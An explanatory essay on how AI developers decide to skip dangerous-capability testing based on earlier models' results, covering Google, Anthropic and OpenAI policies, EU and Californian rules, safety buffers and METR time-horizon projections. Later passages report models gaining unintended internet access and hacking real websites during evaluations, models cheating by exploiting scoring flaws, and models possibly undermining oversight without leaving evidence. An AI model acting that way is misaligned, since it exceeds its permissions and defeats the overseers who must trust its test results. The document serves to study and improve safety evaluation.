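# Using earlier AI models' test results to decide which risk domains can be skipped

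## What it means to skip a risk domain on old evidence

AI developers test their most capable models before release to find out whether those models could help someone cause severe harm. In a dangerous capability test, testers give a model tasks that stand in for part of a harmful project, such as breaking into a practice computer network or finding the fault in a virology experiment, and count how many it completes. Because a model may refuse tasks it is able to do, they often test a version with most of its refusals removed. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, an April 2025 report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large developers, lists this among common good practices.

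Developers sort these tests by risk domain, a kind of severe harm that they assess as a unit. Typical domains are chemical and biological weapons (often grouped with radiological and nuclear ones), cyberattacks, and AI systems that do AI research on their own. Some developers also include the manipulation of people's beliefs. When earlier models have scored far below the danger level in a domain, a developer may leave that domain untested on the next model or give it only a light check, a quick and mostly automated test that helps decide whether more testing is needed. Either decision is a skip judgment. It saves a lot of work, but it is wrong if the new model has reached the danger level.

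### Thresholds and full assessments

A threshold is the capability level in a risk domain at which a developer says stronger safeguards are needed. According to the *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report*, Google DeepMind identifies the main ways a model could lead to severe harm, then defines the threshold as the smallest set of capabilities a model would need to enable them. In its 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic sets one threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons at the point where a model could replace one of a small number of world-leading specialists.

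These are descriptions in words, and no test measures them directly, so someone has to decide which test and what score would count as replacing a specialist. Findings are therefore often phrased in the negative. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not "rule out" critical hacking ability in Astra, a model it was preparing for release.

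A full assessment is the complete set of tests, expert probing and analysis that a developer uses to reach such a finding. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) names three main methods for weapons and hacking risks. Automated tests are the quickest to run; one consists of 322 questions about practical virology, written by specialists with doctorates. In expert red-teaming, specialists question the model at length, as a capable attacker might. In human uplift trials, one group of people gets the model and another gets only ordinary resources, and the uplift is the difference in how well the groups do at a task resembling part of an attack.

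### Why developers ration them

Automated comparisons with earlier models take days, according to the Frontier Model Forum. Closer tests of whether a model removes a particular obstacle to an attack take from a few days to a couple of weeks, or longer if they find something worrying. Uplift trials are slower still. According to *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), large ones take months to plan, run and analyse, while developers update their models far more often than that.

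Money is short too. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that a client asked the evaluation company EquiStamp for a harder hacking test. EquiStamp's head said that to build it responsibly, his team would have to buy information about unpublished software flaws, at $50,000 to $100,000 each. Other testers told Axios that they often share one connection to the model and soon reach its usage cap.

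Release dates can also limit the time available for testing. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push*, citing the *Financial Times*, reported that testers had six months for GPT-4 but that OpenAI was allowing days for newer models. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a list of published access times compiled with an AI model's help and only spot-checked by miclchen, also suggests that testing time has shrunk, though unevenly. The evaluator METR had three weeks for GPT-5 in 2025. The UK's AI Security Institute had three working days for Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026, and the outside evaluator Apollo Research gave no formal assessment of that model because the experiments it wanted would have taken too long to develop. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most such work.

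### Three ways to skip

A developer can leave a domain off its list entirely. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas and no longer includes persuasion, a change explained in OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework*. The company has since written a separate document to meet legal requirements, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers harmful manipulation. A developer may omit a domain because it thinks the harm is too mild for the list or better handled by other rules. But when the reason is low scores, omission is the riskiest way to skip a domain, because the developer has no later test planned that would reveal a mistake.

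A developer can also keep the domain on its list but not repeat a full assessment for a new model. Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025) describes this approach for Claude Opus 4.1, which the company considered too small a step beyond Claude Opus 4 to require new tests under its written rules. Anthropic voluntarily ran some automated tests, but it arranged no new pre-release testing by government partners and wrote that the outside results for Opus 4 "remain relevant".

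The developer can instead plan a light check in place of the full assessment. For chemical and biological risks, Anthropic ran only automated tests on Claude Opus 4.8, with no expert red-teaming or uplift trials. It had already run its full set of tests on a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, and found it below the threshold for new kinds of weapons. Anthropic treated Opus 4.8's chemical risk as "bounded" by what chemical weapons specialists had found in Mythos Preview, because Opus 4.8 scored no better than that model overall on the biology tests or on an organic chemistry test.

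Developers don't skip domains for every modest update. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) covers a model built on its immediate predecessor, yet it reports a finding for every domain in the company's framework, including one from expert red-teaming on weapons. The model stayed below every threshold, but in two domains, weapons and hacking, it reached the lower alert level that Google sets as a warning.

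### The reasoning in four steps

In each of these forms, the developer uses old results to decide whether to skip a domain in the same way. It starts with the level last measured in an earlier model, adds the gain it assumes since then, allows for whatever the old test may have missed, and checks how far the result is from the threshold.

Suppose a hacking test has 100 tasks and the developer's experts set the threshold at 60 solved. The earlier model solved 30. Each recent model has solved about 10 more than the one before, so the developer assumes the new model will solve 10 more too. It also thinks the earlier model could have solved another 5 with better tools. That gives the new model an expected score of 45, 15 short of the threshold, so the developer skips the domain. Each row of the table changes one of the four figures and leaves the others the same.

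| Step | Assumed | True | New model's real level | Real threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last measured level | 30 | 50 | 65 | 60 |
| Gain since then | 10 | 30 | 65 | 60 |
| Ability the old test missed | 5 | 25 | 65 | 60 |
| Threshold | 60 | 40 | 45 | 40 |

In every row, a domain is wrongly skipped. The starting level could be too low because the score of 30 came from an early training snapshot, and the released version would have solved 50.

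The estimated gain could be wrong because the developer changed how it trains its models. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after a model's initial training, such as letting it use more computing power while it works out an answer. An estimate based on the size of the initial training run will miss these improvements.

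The old test could have missed much of the model's ability because the testers did too little to draw it out, a step called elicitation. They may have given the model a poor scaffold (the software that lets it use tools and work through many steps) or a small inference budget (the computing it may use on a task). Faulty scoring can also make a model look less capable than it is. On a test of designing DNA fragments that evade screening by companies that make DNA to order, Anthropic graded Opus 4.8 as succeeding for seven of ten pathogens and the stronger Mythos Preview for none. Anthropic attributed the zero mainly to its grading script, which had wrongly penalised a reasonable approach. The company does not rely on that test for threshold decisions, but anyone who had accepted the old score would have started from far too low an estimate of the model's ability.

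The experts may have set the threshold too high, in which case attackers could do serious damage with a model that solves only 40. The Frontier Model Forum considers translating scores into real-world danger one of the hardest parts of the work.

Small errors also add up. Any one of the four figures could be wrong by 5 in the dangerous direction without doing harm, but if all four are, the new model is at 60 and the true threshold is at 55.

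In practice, the 30 may come from a hacking test and the assumed gain from a general coding benchmark, in which case nobody has shown that the two can be added. In *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, Reynolds (2026) argues more generally that evidence can support each of two inferences without supporting the chain that joins them. The joined steps have to match in the system they describe, the conditions, the outcome and the period, or somebody has to supply separate evidence for the join.

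The estimate is easier when the new model is weaker than one that has had a full assessment, because there is no gain to estimate. Anthropic argued this way about Opus 4.8, and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 makes a similar comparison with Claude Fable 5 when discussing the risk of the model acting against its developers' intentions. A critic on the forum LessWrong, in *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, objects that the argument seems to require a new model that is no stronger on any relevant axis. Opus 4.8 did beat Mythos Preview at predicting how well a set of RNA sequences would work. Anthropic responded by adding a measure limited to the sequences each model ranked highest, which are the ones a laboratory would make, and Opus 4.8 did much worse on it. That restriction is sensible, but a measure added to explain away an awkward result deserves less trust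 than one fixed beforehand. The critic's condition is probably too strict, since one stronger skill is not enough to make a weapon if the other necessary skills are missing. However, a lower overall score cannot show that the new model is also weaker at the skill that matters most.

### Stale priors and reasonable mistakes

In statistics, a prior is what someone believes before seeing new evidence. A stale prior is a belief about a new model's capability that people base on earlier models' results and keep after the conditions behind those results have changed. Age alone does not make it stale. A year-old score may still be a fair guide if the tools, computing allowance and training methods have stayed the same, but a much better scaffold may make even last month's score misleading.

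A skip can turn out wrong even if the prior wasn't stale and the developer wasn't careless. Suppose the new model in the example gained 30 tasks. If the previous three models had gained 8, 10 and 12 under the same training methods, and quick automated tests of the new one showed nothing unusual, then the skip was reasonable given the evidence available, though it turned out wrong. But if the developer had just introduced reasoning training, which uses reinforcement learning to teach a model to work through a problem at length before answering, and had seen the model's coding scores double, then the skip was unreasonable, and would have been even if the model had happened to score 45.

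Reynolds applies the philosopher Nelson Goodman's idea that the same observations always fit more than one rule for extending them. Past scores of 10, 20 and 30 fit equally well with the rule that each model gains 10 and the rule that each model gains 10 until the training method changes. To choose between these rules, the developer has to draw on what it knows about how it built the new model. Information it could easily have obtained should count too, so a developer that passed up a two-day automated test can hardly claim in its defense that it had no evidence of a jump.

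### The case for relying on old results

Closely related models tend to perform similarly. When Anthropic ran its voluntary tests on Opus 4.1, the model scored 0.48 on a set of creative biology questions, against 0.47 for Opus 4. On two long virology tasks it scored 0.86 and 0.67, against 0.84 and 0.72. It solved 18 of 35 hacking challenges, and Opus 4 had solved 16. Opus 4's results would have been close estimates for all four. This supports reusing old results, but only weakly, because it comes from automated tests on one pair of models.

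Progress is also often smooth enough to extrapolate. The Frontier Model Forum observes that developers who raise capability in small, planned steps meet fewer surprises, and that even a large measurement error would not bring a model near a threshold it is far below. Close to a threshold, there is no such margin for error. Average progress can also be smooth while particular skills jump. In Google DeepMind's own figures, Gemini 3.7 Flash improved on its predecessor by 2.4 percentage points on a test of expert reasoning across many subjects and by 16.7 points on long software engineering tasks. A forecast of hacking ability based on the first figure would differ greatly from one based on the second.

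The practical argument for skipping a domain is that specialists can work on the domain where the model is closest to danger instead of spending a week confirming that a minor update is still harmless. Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator who often criticises the developers' safety testing, accepted in *Opus 4.1 Is An Incremental Improvement* that there has to be some cut-off, or the smallest revision would require a full round of tests. The Frontier Model Forum doubts that large simulations of an attack are feasible, or even informative, for every model. It adds that developers may prefer to test too many models in depth, because missing a dangerous capability is worse than running an unnecessary test.

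*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* proposes a method for reusing old results. Researchers would train a statistical model on past uplift trials and use it to forecast a new version's uplift from cheap benchmark scores. They would run new human trials only as spot checks or when the forecast passes a preset level. The forecasts would be only as good as the link between benchmark scores and uplift in the older models, and a change in tools or training could break that link without showing up in the scores.

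## The rules for reusing an earlier model's result

For now, developers decide whether an old result still counts by applying rules they have written themselves. They publish these rules in frontier safety policies, which set out the severe risks they test for and how they will respond. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve such policies. Nine, all except those of Cohere, xAI and NVIDIA, include commitments on when or how often to test. Only seven commit to bringing out a model's full ability during testing. Naver and Magic, for example, commit to a testing schedule but not to this, so either company could retest on time and still underestimate what its model can do.

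The important part of each rule is its trigger, the event after which the developer can no longer rely on the old result and must run a new full assessment. If a gain in capability doesn't set off the trigger, the old result stands and nobody tests the gain.

### Google's two conditions

Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) requires a full assessment of every new frontier model before its first release outside the company, except for low-risk releases such as giving a few trusted testers access. A later version of the same model needs another full assessment only if it has either meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance, and Google also believes that the increase could materially undermine its reasons for considering the model's risks acceptable.

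The second condition gives Google a lot of discretion. In the earlier example of a hacking test with 100 tasks and a threshold of 60, suppose a later version solves 45 where the last fully assessed version solved 30. That is surely a material increase. Google could still keep the old assessment if it thought that being 15 tasks below the threshold was enough to justify release. But it would need a full assessment to find out whether 15 is enough, so it has to guess before deciding whether to run one.

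Google checks for such increases with what it calls a material capability change assessment. It runs this assessment on various versions of a model as each finishes a round of post-training, the training that follows the large initial run. Staff consider the version's origin and size, the kinds of input and output it handles, and its scores on general benchmarks. They may then run shortened risk-domain tests to confirm that the model is still below the thresholds.

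This check is well designed in two ways. Google runs it after post-training, which has produced many recent gains, and compares the new version with the last one that had a full assessment rather than with the previous release. If Google compared each version only with the one before it, ten versions could each gain 3 tasks and raise the hacking score from 30 to 60 without any single step looking material.

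The check includes general benchmarks as standard, but the shortened risk-domain tests are optional, so a reviewer could miss an uneven jump like the one Gemini 3.7 Flash made on long software tasks. Google also gives no numerical threshold for "meaningful" or "material", so outsiders cannot tell when a new assessment is due.

The trigger also depends on a new version of the model. If someone builds a much better scaffold around an unchanged model, the check has nothing to compare. Google tries to allow for this by testing with the tools and inference budgets that people are likely to use later, and it monitors models after release. But its assessment rules set no fixed date for retesting an unchanged model.

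Google sets an alert threshold below the real threshold to guard against capability gains between assessments. The gap between the two is the safety buffer. In the hacking example, an alert threshold of 45 tasks would leave a buffer of 15, which is enough if no model gains more than 15 tasks before the next full assessment. Google may test more often or move the alert threshold if progress becomes too fast for the buffer.

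When a model reaches an alert, Google studies how close it is to the real threshold, with outside experts if needed, and draws up a response. If Google decides the model is still far from the threshold, the response may include resetting the alert. This is sometimes right, because a crude test can trigger an alert too early. But it also lets the company respond to an alert by raising the level that triggers it, and readers of the framework have no way to tell whether a reset was justified.

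Google treats AI research differently from the misuse domains. For weapons or hacking, it wants conservative tests because it assumes that outsiders may work harder than its own testers to bring out a dangerous ability. It does not expect anyone to put much more effort than Google itself into using its models for AI research, so it can use its own rate of progress as evidence of whether a model has reached the AI research threshold. It can also check old test scores against that progress, which it cannot do for biological weapons because it has no comparable everyday experience with them.

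### Anthropic's old figures and new wording

Anthropic used to set numerical thresholds for when a model needed a new full assessment. Version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) required one if the model was "notably more capable" than the last model to have had one. A fourfold increase in "Effective Compute" or six months' accumulated improvement in fine-tuning and elicitation was enough to qualify. The executive responsible for the policy could also order an assessment at any time. Otherwise, the policy required no further testing.

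Effective Compute expresses a performance gain as an increase in training computation. A new model has four times the Effective Compute of an old one if it does as well on the relevant tasks as the old one would have done with four times the training computation. Both better algorithms and more hardware can therefore raise it. Anthropic planned to track Effective Compute during initial training, using a weighted mix of datasets relevant to its thresholds, such as coding and science. It called the method new and still open to research.

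The six-month trigger was meant to cover gains made after initial training, and it was based on elapsed time because Anthropic had no metric for those gains. If the company had introduced reasoning training two months after a full assessment and doubled the model's hacking score, Effective Compute, as defined, would not have changed, and the six-month trigger would still have been four months away. The next assessment could have happened sooner only at the executive's discretion.

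The old policy did, however, require a full assessment to include an informal forecast of how much further training and elicitation might raise the results before the next round. If a model's results fell just below a threshold, the executive could limit further training to less than the usual fourfold increase until stronger safeguards were ready, so the wait between assessments could be shorter.

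The six-month limit was originally three months. Anthropic's public log of policy changes (2026) includes a 2024 admission that the company finished one round of tests three days after the three-month limit. Anthropic doubled the interval to avoid rushed, lower-quality elicitation. Testers with more time may get a more accurate score, but the company also has to rely on the previous score for longer.

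Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, in force since July, uses neither of the old figures. Anthropic now promises a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its publicly released models and some of its internal ones. Between reports, it must publish a separate analysis if it releases a model it judges "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analysed publicly. It must also publish one within 30 days if an internal model poses a significantly greater risk from misalignment (the model acting against its developers' intentions) or from automated research. It may analyse similar models together if it justifies the grouping.

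Anthropic does not define "significantly", and it openly acknowledges that it cannot yet specify in advance which tests will show that a model has passed a danger level. This leaves the trigger almost entirely to Anthropic's judgment. Zvi Mowshowitz makes this complaint about version 3.0 in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, arguing that a policy built on flexibility and "strong argument" comes down to trust. Still, dropping the old Effective Compute number reduced outside oversight less than it might seem. Outsiders could read the number, but only Anthropic could calculate whether a model had reached it.

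The change in the point of comparison may matter more. Under version 2.2, Anthropic compared a new model with the last one to undergo a full assessment. Under version 3.4, a public analysis in an ordinary system card is enough to make a model part of the baseline, even if the tests behind it were light. Each model in a series could then be slightly stronger than the last without any of them triggering a separate analysis. The regular Risk Reports limit this drift because they must cover every public model, but the policy lets Anthropic decide how much new testing they include.

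An overall comparison can also understate a gain. Anthropic's internal system Model 2 was about 1.5 points ahead of Claude Mythos 5 on a general capability index, which Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), equates to roughly a month's progress. On a test of whether a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8% and Claude Mythos 5 scored 50.3%. Mowshowitz suspects that the index underrates Model 2 because Anthropic did not bother to give an internal model many general skills. Anthropic covered Model 2 in its next Risk Report, but a company that relied on the index alone might have missed the gain.

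### How Anthropic has applied its rules

METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the February 2026 Risk Report applied only to Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models. Mowshowitz describes the step from Opus 4.6 to Claude Mythos Preview as worth several ordinary releases, so it would have been hard to argue that the earlier report was enough. Anthropic wrote a separate report on whether Mythos Preview might take harmful actions on its own.

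When a new model is a small step beyond an earlier one, the developer starts from the earlier analysis. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic described how its new findings "affect or change" the analysis in its most recent Risk Report. This saves work and makes the reliance on earlier results visible. It also shifts the burden of proof slightly, because the writers start with an existing conclusion and look for reasons to amend it.

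The system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 uses both new and reused evidence. For hacking, Anthropic reported new results, in which the models matched or beat Mythos 5 across its internal tests. For misalignment risk, it referred readers to the August 2026 Risk Report, which covered models as of 15 July. In that report, Anthropic had raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low" after disclosures about how models had behaved during hacking tests, and it kept the higher rating for the new models.

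### OpenAI and the missing GPT-4.1 system card

OpenAI published Version 2 of its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, and METR still listed that version in December 2025. The framework covers deployments that could plausibly reach a threshold whose risks OpenAI's existing safeguards do not address. This includes every frontier model OpenAI plans to release, but it includes an incremental update only if the update brings an unexpectedly large gain in capability. Covered models get "scalable evaluations", which are mostly automated, and OpenAI can follow these with "deep dives" such as expert red-teaming or uplift trials.

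In the first version, from December 2023, OpenAI said it would test whenever effective compute more than doubled and after major algorithmic breakthroughs. The later wording has no such number and relies on the word "unexpectedly". Staff cannot tell whether an update has changed a model unexpectedly until they measure it, and if they look only at general benchmarks, they will miss an unexpected change in virology ability.

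OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to software developers on 14 April 2025, the day before it published the new framework, and issued no system card. The company said this was because GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems work, later added that the model added no new kinds of input or output and was no more intelligent than o3, OpenAI's stronger reasoning model.

Whether GPT-4.1 was a small step depends on which model it is compared with. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, OpenAI reported scores of 54.6% for GPT-4.1 and 33.2% for GPT-4o. A rule that compared each model with its direct predecessor would surely have flagged that gain. But GPT-4.1 was weaker than o3, and OpenAI could argue, as Anthropic later did for Opus 4.8, that a stronger system's assessment already covered the risk. The argument is reasonable, but outsiders could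 not check it on the day of release because OpenAI released o3 and its system card two days after GPT-4.1. Without a system card for GPT-4.1, OpenAI had published no domain-by-domain case for leaving tests out, though it may still have run them.

### Reuse under European and Californian law

The EU's code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, explicitly allows them to reuse an earlier model's result. If a developer treats a new model as "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model for a particular risk, it can skip some duties, including bringing in independent outside evaluators for that risk.

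The conditions are stricter than those in the companies' own policies. The developer must not foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause the harm. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on each relevant lightweight benchmark, apart from a negligible margin or minor gains that add no material risk. A large gain on one of these benchmarks would rule out reuse even if the model's average score had fallen. The developer must also not know of any difference in the model's design, abilities, tendencies or safeguards that could be expected to raise the risk.

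Because the comparison applies to each risk separately, a developer could reuse a result for biological weapons and still need a new assessment for hacking. This is better than comparing models as a whole. However, the benchmarks can miss an ability that they do not test, and a developer can only report differences it knows about. A model that was on the market before the code's publication can also serve as the reference model without having gone through the code's full assessment, provided the developer knows enough about it and has no other reason to consider its risks unacceptable. In a chain of comparisons, the first may therefore be the least reliable.

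According to METR, the code also requires developers to define measurable risk tiers, including at least one the model has not yet reached. This should prevent developers from running out of tiers to test against, although a tier is useful only if the tests can still detect improvement near it.

California instead holds large developers to their own published frameworks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, report that the state's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework, though it is unclear what would count as a violation. Google has written that it "may" run light hacking tests on later versions, so there is little to enforce. If it had promised to test every later version, a missed test would be a plain breach. Such a law also gives companies a reason to avoid precise promises.

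### Earlier models as evidence about a new model's behaviour

The reused results discussed so far measured ability. In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic drew a similar inference about how its models tend to behave. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026), a LessWrong post, explains the reasoning, which concerns Mythos 5 and Model 2. The report claims that a model is very unlikely to be severely misaligned across a wide range of situations without anyone noticing.

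The first of Anthropic's four supporting arguments relied on earlier models. Anthropic had trained the new models in similar ways, so it assumed they would behave similarly. It also assumed that it would have detected any severe, widespread misalignment in the earlier models. It had seen none, so it concluded that such misalignment was unlikely in the new models too.

The argument had a precedent in Anthropic's (2025) pilot report on Claude Opus 4, which the company wrote in a form it could reuse for similar later models. That report covered Opus 4.1 but not Sonnet 4.5 or Haiku 4.5, both of which were out by the time Anthropic finalised it in October. "Experience with prior models" was later the first heading under the first claim in both Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Opus 4.6 and its February *Risk Report* (2026).

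Evidence about an earlier model's behaviour is harder to reuse than a test score. A developer can rerun a hacking test on a new model in days, but the absence of observed misbehaviour in an old model is useful only if someone would have noticed it misbehaving. Anthropic's argument that someone would have noticed depends on another claim in the report, that its models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to undermine the company's oversight without leaving evidence. Anthropic accepts that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false.

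Recent events give some reason for doubt. Mowshowitz points to an evaluation in which Anthropic's models had unintended internet access 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic found out only through a large retrospective review, which it began after a separate incident at OpenAI. The delay is more troubling because the actions were not hidden, and Anthropic had records of them but had not noticed. For a time it could truthfully have written that it had observed no such incident. Mowshowitz still accepts the conclusion about widespread misalignment, assuming that Model 2 resembles earlier Claude models in this respect.

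That assumption of similarity is the other weak point. Earlier models are poor evidence about traits that appear only above a certain level of capability. A model that can't deceive its overseers will leave traces when it tries, so its record is weak evidence about a model that can. The inference is safest when the gain in capability is small. Anthropic judged Model 2 to be only slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5, so experience with Mythos 5 should be fairly informative about it. The same argument would have been much weaker for the move from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview.

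The size of a step between models is becoming difficult to judge. In the part of the August report quoted in Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic was less confident about Model 2 than in earlier assessments because its most concrete task-based tests "no longer capture increases" in capability. Once a model has solved nearly every task, a much more capable successor can score only a point or two higher. According to the LessWrong post, Anthropic's own figures also show capability growing faster than linearly over time. If that continues, a developer that expects the next step to match the last one will tend to underestimate it.

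### Waiting for a jump

Most of these triggers are somewhat circular, because the developer runs its most thorough tests after it has noticed a jump, but those tests may be the only ones able to reveal the jump. Stelling and colleagues at the risk-management organisation SaferAI note that AI capabilities can improve rapidly and unpredictably, possibly before adequate safeguards exist, and that better scaffolds or new methods of attack can increase the threat from an unchanged model. If they are right, testing should not wait until somebody notices a jump.

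One study scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34%, and the median was 18%. On risk analysis and evaluation, the part that covers thresholds, a framework combining the best practices found across the companies would have scored only 39%. The scores measure written commitments, so a low score means that outsiders can count on little, though the company may test more than it promises.

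Developers can answer that safety buffers are meant for this problem. If the alert is far enough below the threshold, a company can miss a jump in ability for a while and still catch the model at the next full assessment, before it becomes dangerous. Stelling and colleagues also want thresholds to include safety margins because dangerous abilities may appear unexpectedly, so the two sides disagree mainly about whether the existing margins are good enough.

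In the hacking example, the buffer of 15 would fail against a jump of 10 if poor elicitation had made the last score 10 too low. The developer therefore needs an accurate starting score and a reasonable estimate of the largest jump that could occur before the next full assessment. Google's promise to adjust the buffer when progress accelerates helps only if its lighter checks detect the acceleration in time.

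Anthropic has said this was difficult in practice. Its first policy called for a buffer equal to a sixfold increase in scaling. In 2024, Anthropic acknowledged that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish such a buffer, and that its methods could not predict one with confidence. It had relied on observation and rough predictions instead. It considered the risk minimal because capabilities were then improving fairly smoothly with scale, but warned that quantitative predictions might become necessary later. A buffer set this way protects well against ordinary progress but much less against the kind of sudden change that worries the critics.

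## How long an old result stays valid

How much protection a safety buffer gives depends on how fast models improve. A developer that knows the pace can work out when a new model might cross the threshold, and should stop relying on the old result before then. Percentage scores are awkward for tracking that pace because they cannot rise above 100 and some points are harder to gain than others. In November 2025, METR used a different measure, the time horizon, to project how capable OpenAI's models could become by April 2026. Later measurements give a rough check on that projection.

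### Measuring ability in hours of human work

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) defines a model's time horizon as the length of task that the model completes half the time, with length measured by how long a skilled person takes. The model itself may finish much sooner. In a summary of the paper, METR explained that it makes sense to measure length because AI agents often struggle more with stringing many actions together than with any single step.

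To estimate a horizon, METR collects software tasks of very different lengths. It times skilled people doing them, or estimates the time where it has no measurement, and then has the model attempt every task. Success rates fall as tasks get longer, and METR fits a curve to that decline. One way to write the curve is:

success rate = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls. When t equals h, the success rate is one half.

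METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, on 170 tasks and estimated its time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes. The 95% confidence interval ran from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. The model reached an 80% success rate only on tasks of about 30 minutes or less.

Those two points put b at roughly 0.8, which means the curve predicts that the model would complete about 16% of 20-hour tasks. A model may therefore complete some tasks well beyond its horizon, and someone who can make many attempts and recognise a good result may not need a 50% success rate. But on the two tasks that METR thought would take a programmer more than 20 hours, the model and an earlier snapshot of it failed all ten of their combined attempts.

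### Turning a gap into a date

The best models' horizons have grown roughly exponentially, so the natural unit of progress is a doubling. The time left before a model reaches a threshold is then:

time until the threshold = doubling time × log₂(threshold ÷ true current level)

The logarithm is the number of doublings between the model's true current level and the threshold. The true current level is the measured level multiplied by a correction for weak elicitation, which is 1 if the testers drew out everything the model could do and 2 if they drew out half.

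In this example, the threshold is a 20-hour time horizon and the current model is GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR chose 20 hours as a level it was confident OpenAI would not pass within six months, and argued that models below it would still pose little risk of the kinds it was studying. It did not consider a 20-hour horizon dangerous. The formula therefore gives the time until METR's argument no longer applies, which may be well before a model becomes dangerous.

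An increase from 2 hours 42 minutes to 20 hours is about 2.9 doublings. METR's original paper found a doubling time of seven months for 2019 to 2025 and a faster recent trend of about four months. The last column of the table uses three and a half months, or 105 days, which is close to the 109 days in METR's data for models released since 2024.

| Starting level | Doublings to 20 hours | Months left at 7 months per doubling | At 4 months | At 3.5 months |
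|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2h42m, METR's main estimate | 2.9 | 20 | 12 | 10 |
| 3h28m, leaving out seven faulty tasks | 2.5 | 18 | 10 | 9 |
| 5h15m, also counting cheating as success | 1.9 | 14 | 8 | 7 |
| 5h50m, top of the confidence interval | 1.8 | 12 | 7 | 6 |

The same test result could therefore stay valid for 20 months or for six. The middle rows come from METR's own checks. METR reviewed failed attempts and found seven tasks that were ambiguous or needed something the model had no access to. It also recalculated the estimate, counting the model's cheating, such as exploiting a flaw in the scoring, as success. Together, these two choices nearly double the estimate. Each factor of two in missed capability shortens the time a result stays valid by one doubling time.

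Poor elicitation can be just as harmful. When METR ran the model in Codex, OpenAI's own coding scaffold, it estimated a horizon of less than an hour, though on a slightly different set of tasks. An evaluator who had used only that scaffold would have underestimated the starting horizon by at least 1.4 doublings and, at four months per doubling, trusted the result for almost six months too long.

A developer can also use the formula to work out how far below a threshold a model must be for a given testing schedule to be safe. Anthropic's current policy allows up to six months between Risk Reports. At a four-month doubling time, a horizon grows 2.8-fold in six months, so the threshold must be at least 2.8 times the model's horizon at the start of that period. If the last test also missed half of the model's ability, the threshold must be at least 5.7 times the measured horizon.

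All of this assumes that each doubling of task length is equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested that assumption on 228 tasks and 26 models, using a more flexible curve. He found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Outside that range, difficulty rises fairly evenly with each doubling, so counting doublings from 2h42m to 20 hours is reasonable.

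The doubling time is more doubtful, because it comes partly from years when models were still progressing through shorter, easier tasks. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) puts GPT-4 at tasks of about 4 minutes in March 2023 and o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, at tasks of about 40 minutes in December 2024. A pace measured over that period might be too fast for longer tasks, but growth did not slow once models had passed that range.

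The human times are uncertain too, because METR often has few human attempts at a task and sometimes no successful ones. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, included this uncertainty in METR's analysis. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were less stable. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which is 1.2 doublings, or almost five months at the four-month pace. If this is right, evaluators know the speed of progress better than they know any given model's time horizon.

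### METR's projection for OpenAI

METR's method had already changed once by then. In August 2025, it had found that "incremental development" beyond GPT-5, meaning any improvement no larger than the step from o3 to GPT-5, was unlikely to be dangerous. This finding could never expire, because a bigger jump would fall outside it, but it also gave no indication of when to test again. It was circular in the same way as most of the developers' own triggers. METR acknowledged this and put a time limit on its next finding. The GPT-5.1-Codex-Max report assesses what OpenAI's models could do after another six months of development, assuming no exceptional breakthrough in algorithms or increase in computing power.

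METR bootstrapped its data, meaning it resampled the data many times. Each resample gave a slightly different growth rate for OpenAI's models and horizon for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and METR projected that horizon forward at that growth rate. It started each projection 60 days before the model's release, because OpenAI might have had an equally capable model in-house by then. This added 60 days of growth to every future date. For each date, METR then took the 97.5th percentile of the projections, which only one resample in 40 exceeded.

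Extrapolating the trend gave a worst case of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. METR believed most other ways of extrapolating it would give a bound below 20 hours, and it used 20 hours as its ceiling. Confidential information from OpenAI made METR more confident in that ceiling.

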